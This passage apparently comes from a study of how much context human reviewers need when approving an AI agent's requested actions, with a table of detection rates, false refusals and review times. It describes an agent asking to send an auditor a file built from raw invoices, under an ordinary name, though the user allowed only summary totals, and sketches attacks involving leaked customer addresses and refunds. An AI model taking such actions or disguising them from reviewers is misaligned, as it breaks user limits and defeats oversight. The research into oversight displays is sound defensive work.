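| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
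| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but it took longer to read and made people refuse slightly more legitimate requests. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. People would probably be less alert at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer.

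Showing the exact arguments wasn't enough because some requests were unsafe only in light of earlier events. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, but it had built the file from the raw invoices. The last display showed this history next to the request.

A card could similarly help the worker with attack D by using provenance labels to show that an address in the reply came from another customer's record. To help with attack C, it would have to show the courier's delivery record next to the refund.
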